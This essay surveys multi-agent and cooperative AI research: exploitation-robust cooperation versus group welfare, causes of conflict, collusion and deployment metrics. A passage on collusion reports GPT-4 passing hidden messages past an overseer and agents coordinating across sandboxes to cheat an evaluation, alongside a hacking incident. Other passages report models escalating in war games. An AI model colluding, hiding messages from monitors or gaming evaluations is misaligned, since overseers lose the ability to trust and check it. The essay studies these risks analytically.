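Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that some remedies, such as requiring all agents to use the same learning algorithm or changing the agents' objectives, are unlikely to work when self-interested companies develop agents independently. Shared rewards and built-in guilt both change agents' objectives. A principal could still adopt either for its own agent alone, but it would then lose out, as the agents trained on summed rewards did in Trust-and-Split.

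One developer or government might pull so far ahead that it has no serious rivals. Clifton grants that this would, at first sight, make conflict less likely, at least once that actor was dominant. But a race for dominance could itself be dangerous, and scholars of international relations have long disagreed about which distributions of power are safest.

Many of the agents that interact may also be copies of one model, since software is easy to duplicate. Some decision theorists argue that an agent facing a near-copy should cooperate even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the copy will probably make the same choice. Copies would also tend to share conventions, which would help them coordinate in games like Bach or Stravinsky. But copies can still have conflicting objectives, as when two of them negotiate a price for different principals.

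### Would selection remove exploitable agents?

The ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma shows when selection works. Suppose agents meet at random, and principals copy whichever agents earn the most. If half the agents always cooperate and half always defect, the cooperators average 15 points and the defectors 30, so the defectors take over.

Tit-for-tat can resist them. If it makes up a share *x* of the population and the rest always defect, the averages are

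tit-for-tat: 30*x* + 9(1 − *x*) = 9 + 21*x*

always-defect: 14*x* + 10(1 − *x*) = 10 + 4*x*.

Tit-for-tat earns more once *x* is above 1/17, or about 6%. Below that, the defectors win.

Once the defectors have gone, however, selection stops removing exploitable agents. Tit-for-tat and always-cooperate both earn 30 from every partner, so the share of unconditional cooperators, *y*, can drift upwards. A new defector would average 50*y* + 14(1 − *y*), which exceeds 30 when *y* is above four ninths, and defection can then spread again. An exploitable agent can therefore look successful for a long time in a population with no exploiters.

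Selection also affects what safety research needs to provide. A principal whose agent loses money to exploiters has a strong reason to fix it, but much less reason to prevent a rare disaster, because others bear part of the harm and the agent may earn well for years before one occurs. In the version of Chicken with a crash worth −100, the threat to dare back raised the principal's average return even though it caused a crash in one encounter in a thousand. Hammond and colleagues' list of multi-agent risks includes harmful dispositions that result from competition. Commercial pressure is thus likely to produce some resistance to exploitation without help from safety researchers, but less likely to produce caution about disasters.

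### Why capable agents might fight

It isn't obvious that intelligent agents would fight, since fighting wastes resources they could have divided. Clifton gives the example of two countries that dispute a territory worth *d* to each. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and each side would use up resources worth *c* in fighting it. War is then worth *pd* − *c* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to the second. If they let a trusted simulation of the war decide who gets the territory, they can expect *pd* and (1 − *p*)*d*, so each is better off by *c*. With *d* = 10, *p* = 0.6 and *c* = 2, war is worth 4 and 2, and the simulation is worth 6 and 4.

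The Center on Long-Term Risk lists five reasons why agents might fight anyway:

- They are uncertain about each other's strength or resolve, and each has a reason to exaggerate its own. If both countries in the example believe they have an 80% chance of winning, each expects 8 − 2 = 6 from war. No division of a territory worth 10 can give them both that much.
- They can't commit to keeping an agreement. A country may refuse to give up half the territory if the other could use that half to seize the rest.
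- They misread each other's actions and punish defections that never happened.
- They make incompatible commitments, as when both drivers in Chicken bind themselves to drive straight.
- They lack the motivation to find an agreement, or want to harm each other for its own sake.

The first four causes can affect agents that serve their principals faithfully. Only the fifth would be a failure of alignment, in which an agent pursues something its principal didn't want. Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily remove the first cause. The Center argues that an agent's data may fit several very different models of its opponent, especially when the opponent is hiding its intentions.

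Resistance to exploitation does little about the first two causes, and it can worsen the next two through quick punishment and firm bargaining. Training every agent on the same group return would do more in principle, because agents with identical goals have nothing to gain by bluffing. But rival principals would have to agree on a welfare function and then verify that everyone had adopted it.

How much these conflicts matter depends on how often they happen and how much harm they do. Suppose a pair of agents loses 1 point per encounter to ordinary friction, and one encounter in a million ends in disaster. The disasters do more harm overall only if the agents lose more than a million points in each. Losses that large are implausible for agents that book meeting rooms, but quite possible for agents that advise armies. Clifton expects that the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively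 as the parties become more capable.

Nobody has a good estimate of the frequency. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 war game in which language models controlled eight simulated nations. All five models tested showed some escalation, even when peaceful options were available. The result is a reason to take the risk seriously, but a war game with 2024 models can't give a rate for current systems.

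### Is disaster easier to prevent than full cooperation?

The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that preventing catastrophic conflict should be easier than preventing it and also securing everything else that people want from cooperation. It also gives two counterarguments. Even if disaster is only one part of the wider problem, the best way to prevent it may be to work on alignment and cooperation in general. Limiting the damage done by agents whose alignment has already failed may also be harder than preventing the failure. The Center still favours working on disasters directly, partly because so few people have tried.

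In Chicken, a driver who always swerves never crashes, so preventing disaster is trivial on its own but difficult when the driver must also avoid being exploited. The simple argument therefore supports avoiding disaster as a goal in its own right better than it supports all three requirements together.

The Center gives several reasons to start work on these problems early, despite the common objection that more capable systems will solve them. It agrees that very intelligent agents will often find ways to cooperate. But alignment may fail before anyone has trustworthy AI assistants to help. Even well-aligned early systems will have to bargain over the design of their successors, and they could lock in bad bargaining habits. Later systems may also compete so fast that they have little time to work out how to cooperate.

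In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center in April 2026, DiGiovanni makes a narrower version of this case. He expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks they might lose the option through an early mistake. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal to make later threats harmless.

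The Center on Long-Term Risk's priorities have changed since it listed the five causes. Its research page has two agendas. One, on safe Pareto improvements, addresses incompatible commitments and other bargaining failures. The other, on personas, covers malicious traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness, which correspond to the fifth cause. According to the Center's *Summer Update 2026*, the persona work is narrowing to malevolent personas, while a staff shortage is holding back the work on safe Pareto improvements.

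Neither agenda centres on training agents to punish exploiters, partly for a reason DiGiovanni gives. An attempt to reduce conflict can backfire by raising an agent's demands, which makes a clash more likely, or by lowering them, which makes the agent easier to exploit. He favours surrogate goals and simulated conflict because, all else equal, they leave the demands unchanged. The organisation that did most to promote the rival objective now focuses on that objective's third requirement.

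### The case for group welfare

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines the field by its aim of helping people and machines improve their joint welfare. It distinguishes two perspectives that closely match the two objectives. The individual perspective is that of one party pursuing its own goals in a cooperative setting, and the planner perspective is that of someone pursuing some notion of social welfare for a whole population, usually through policies and institutions.

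A planner can set rules for agents without choosing their policies. A marketplace can require deposits, and a regulator can set quotas, without knowing how each agent works. Group welfare can therefore be the right objective for a planner, even when the agents belong to rivals. This weakens the argument based on developers being independent, because that argument applies to methods for training agents but not to rules that constrain them.

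Many harms that agents could cause are also ordinary dilemmas over shared resources. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. No single victim can punish it, and each user has a reason to want one, but if everyone had one, the reservation system would stop working.

Retaliation can even make such problems worse. Hammond and colleagues report results from GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which groups of language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. The best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Hammond and colleagues note that when one agent takes too much in dilemmas like these, others often respond by taking more, which speeds up the collapse. An agent that fishes more as soon as its neighbours do protects its share of the catch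 but helps empty the lake. The total catch over many seasons measures this failure directly.

The case for group return is strongest when one operator runs every agent. Failures in that setting are failures of coordination. In one experiment by Hammond and colleagues, two driving models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. General-purpose models failed in 2 of 40 simulations. When the researchers trained one model to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India, the pair failed in 31 of 40. Neither model was exploiting the other, so a test for exploitation would not have detected the problem. The operator needed to notice the low joint score and give both models the same rule.

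### Who counts as the group?

Agents that cooperate at other people's expense can score well on either objective. Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures into three kinds. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, as with the two drivers. Conflict is the same failure among agents with different goals, and includes any outcome that could have been better for one agent without being worse for another. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wanted.

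A market with two sellers shows why collusion is hard to catch. Suppose each seller sets a high or a low price, and their profits follow the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the high price as the cooperative move. Buyers together get 10 when both prices are low and 4 when both are high.

| | Sellers' total | Buyers' total | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both prices low | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Both prices high | 6 | 4 | 10 |

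Two pricing agents that play tit-for-tat will keep prices high. They earn the largest possible return for the sellers, lose little to a seller that undercuts them, and avoid a price war. They therefore do well on both objectives, but leave everyone combined 2 points worse off. Their resistance to exploitation also keeps the cartel stable, because a seller that cuts its price gains for only one round.

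Something like this may already have happened with fairly simple software. In 2017, German petrol stations began to adopt programs that set prices using past prices, the weather and information about competitors. Hammond and colleagues cite a study which found that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% in non-monopoly markets. They regard this as strong evidence that the programs learned to collude, although we can't tell from higher margins alone how the programs achieved them.

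Collusion could also defeat safety measures that depend on agents not cooperating, such as having one AI system check another. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives a more recent example from METR and Redwood Research, in which OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes coordinated to cheat on an evaluation during an incident that also involved hacking the company Hugging Face.

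Adding outsiders to the welfare function would correct the market example, since total welfare is higher when prices are low. But outsiders don't appear in the agents' rewards, so someone has to decide who they are, measure what happens to them and weigh their losses against the agents' gains. The requirement to avoid disaster needs the same correction. If it covers only outcomes that are disastrous for the agents' own principals, it allows a conflict that both sides survive but bystanders do not.

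### Sceptics of the whole field

Some safety researchers doubt that work on learning agents will help much with either objective. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) scored ten research areas by how much they would help prevent catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 2 out of 10 and research on making AI systems interpretable 8, though he calls the scores entirely subjective.

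Critch expected companies to use this research mostly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines that might endanger society. He made a partial exception for research on cooperation between separately trained agents in competitive settings, because it might keep fleets from entering destructive conflicts that also harm people. But he warned that even this work could help machines collude and exclude humans, who might gradually lose influence to systems that cooperate faster and better.

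Critch's exception is close to the case for exploitation-robust cooperation, since it concerns agents trained by different institutions. But his warning applies to any kind of cooperation between machines, so his rating supports exploitation-robust cooperation slightly more than collective return, and supports neither strongly.

In the comments on Critch's post, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned the post's broader outlook. He argued that if developers can make an AI system do what one user wants, they can do the same for a company or a government. He added that AI systems representing people could take part in existing institutions such as markets and democracies, and asked which dangers would remain for technical research to address. He said he would have ranked the research areas differently, though he hadn't yet thought about it deeply.

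Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful representative doesn't automatically make society safer, and might speed up a destructive outcome. He wanted developers to build systems that fit into society from the start, for example by being transparent and visibly fair. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed with some of the criticism of Critch and was much more optimistic that governance would cope without special effort.

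Christiano's argument is strongest where institutions already work. Courts, for instance, deal with the second cause of conflict by enforcing contracts, and they can do that for agents too. The argument is weaker between states, which have no court that can reliably enforce an agreement, and in exchanges too fast for any court to follow. An agent's own bargaining behaviour matters most in these settings.

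### Is skill at resisting exploitation also skill at coercion?

Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that many abilities useful for cooperation are also useful for coercion. An agent that understands its partner can find a good deal or a weakness to exploit. An agent that can make binding commitments can make both promises and threats credible. Punishment often sustains cooperation, so researchers may struggle to teach agents to cooperate without also teaching them to punish.

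They nevertheless propose that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to benefit people overall. One of their arguments is that gains in cooperative skill add up, while gains in coercive skill cancel out when everyone makes them, as two chess players who train equally hard stay evenly matched. They concede that the argument works best for coercion that only transfers wealth. They rely on deterrence for destructive coercion, and point out that nuclear weapons have made the states that own them more careful with one another.

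Deterrence does more to protect the average outcome than to prevent the worst ones. In the example where a crash is worth −100, two agents that always answered a dare with a dare crashed in about 2% of encounters because of a 1% error rate, even though both had planned to yield. The argument that the skills cancel out also requires them to spread widely. If one developer is far ahead, its agents can coerce everyone else's.

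The danger depends on how an agent protects itself. Checking the rule would have protected GPT-OSS-120B, the large model that accepted a false claim that scissors beats rock, without giving it power over its partner. Dafoe and colleagues suggest looking for other abilities like this that favour cooperation. For example, an agent can ignore a partner's messages if listening doesn't benefit it, and a contract that binds both sides may be harder to misuse than a commitment made by one. Opponent shaping and punishment are riskier because they work by changing what the partner does.

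Training agents to punish could also lead them to value harming others for its own sake. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that evolution may have done this to some humans, because punishing people or looking ruthless was once useful, and suggests that some forms of AI training could create similar pressures. In Clifton and Riché's learning tit-for-tat, one of the agent's two networks learns only to minimise the partner's reward. This is harmless in a small matrix game, and nobody has shown that it produces lasting spite, but it would be unwise to train a powerful general-purpose agent this way.

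Cecilia Elena Tilli's list of agent properties for the Cooperative AI Foundation includes exploitability and coerciveness. She says that whether any property on the list is good or bad depends on the agent's other properties and on where it is deployed. An agent that is hard to exploit is a good trading partner if it keeps its promises, but if it is deceptive and quick to threaten, it is more dangerous than a gullible agent with the same goals. Tilli adds that developers may have such strong financial reasons to build in some of these properties that the practical question becomes how to limit the resulting risks.

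### Which objective fits which deployment?

The choice depends mainly on who controls the agents, who else they affect and how bad the worst outcome could be.

| Deployment | Main objective | Most useful metrics |
|---|---|---|
| One operator runs every agent | Group return | Total return across all the versions in use, and harm to outsiders |
| Agents of rival principals meet repeatedly | Exploitation-robust cooperation | Joint return in cross-play, and the agent's own return against defectors and newly trained best responses |
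| Open market | Welfare of buyers and sellers for the rule-maker, limited losses for each trader | Prices compared with a competitive market, buyers' gains, and losses to dishonest traders |
| High-stakes bargaining | Avoiding disaster, then limiting exploitation | Disaster rate in tests that begin with a threat or false alarm, average of the worst outcomes, and size of concessions |

An operator that runs a whole fleet of robots should test old and new versions together, since they may have learned different conventions. If outsiders can send the robots messages or requests, the operator also needs to test how the robots handle them, because outsiders serve other principals.

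When rival principals' agents deal with each other repeatedly, as two companies' purchasing agents might, conditional cooperation works well because each agent can respond to the other's past behaviour and a false alarm leads to just one bad order. Self-play scores are of little use for evaluating these agents. An agent's own return must be considered alongside the joint return, since an extortionate agent can also earn a lot for itself.

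In an open market, the right objective depends on the role. A trader's principal reasonably wants an agent that others can't cheat. The market's operator should want honest trade without collusion on prices, so a high joint return among sellers can be a warning sign. Only the operator is in a position to take the buyers' interests into account, and it can change the market's rules even though it can't retrain the agents.

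High-stakes bargaining, such as a military crisis or a dispute over critical infrastructure, reverses the usual priorities. The parties may never meet again, so an agent gains little by punishing its partner to change its future behavior, and a single mistaken punishment could be irreversible. A principal should accept somewhat worse terms in exchange for a much lower chance of disaster. But it can't accept every demand, because a partner that learns this will keep demanding more. Tests should therefore record what the agent concedes as well as how often it ends up in conflict. Surrogate goals are most attractive in this setting, if both sides can verify them.
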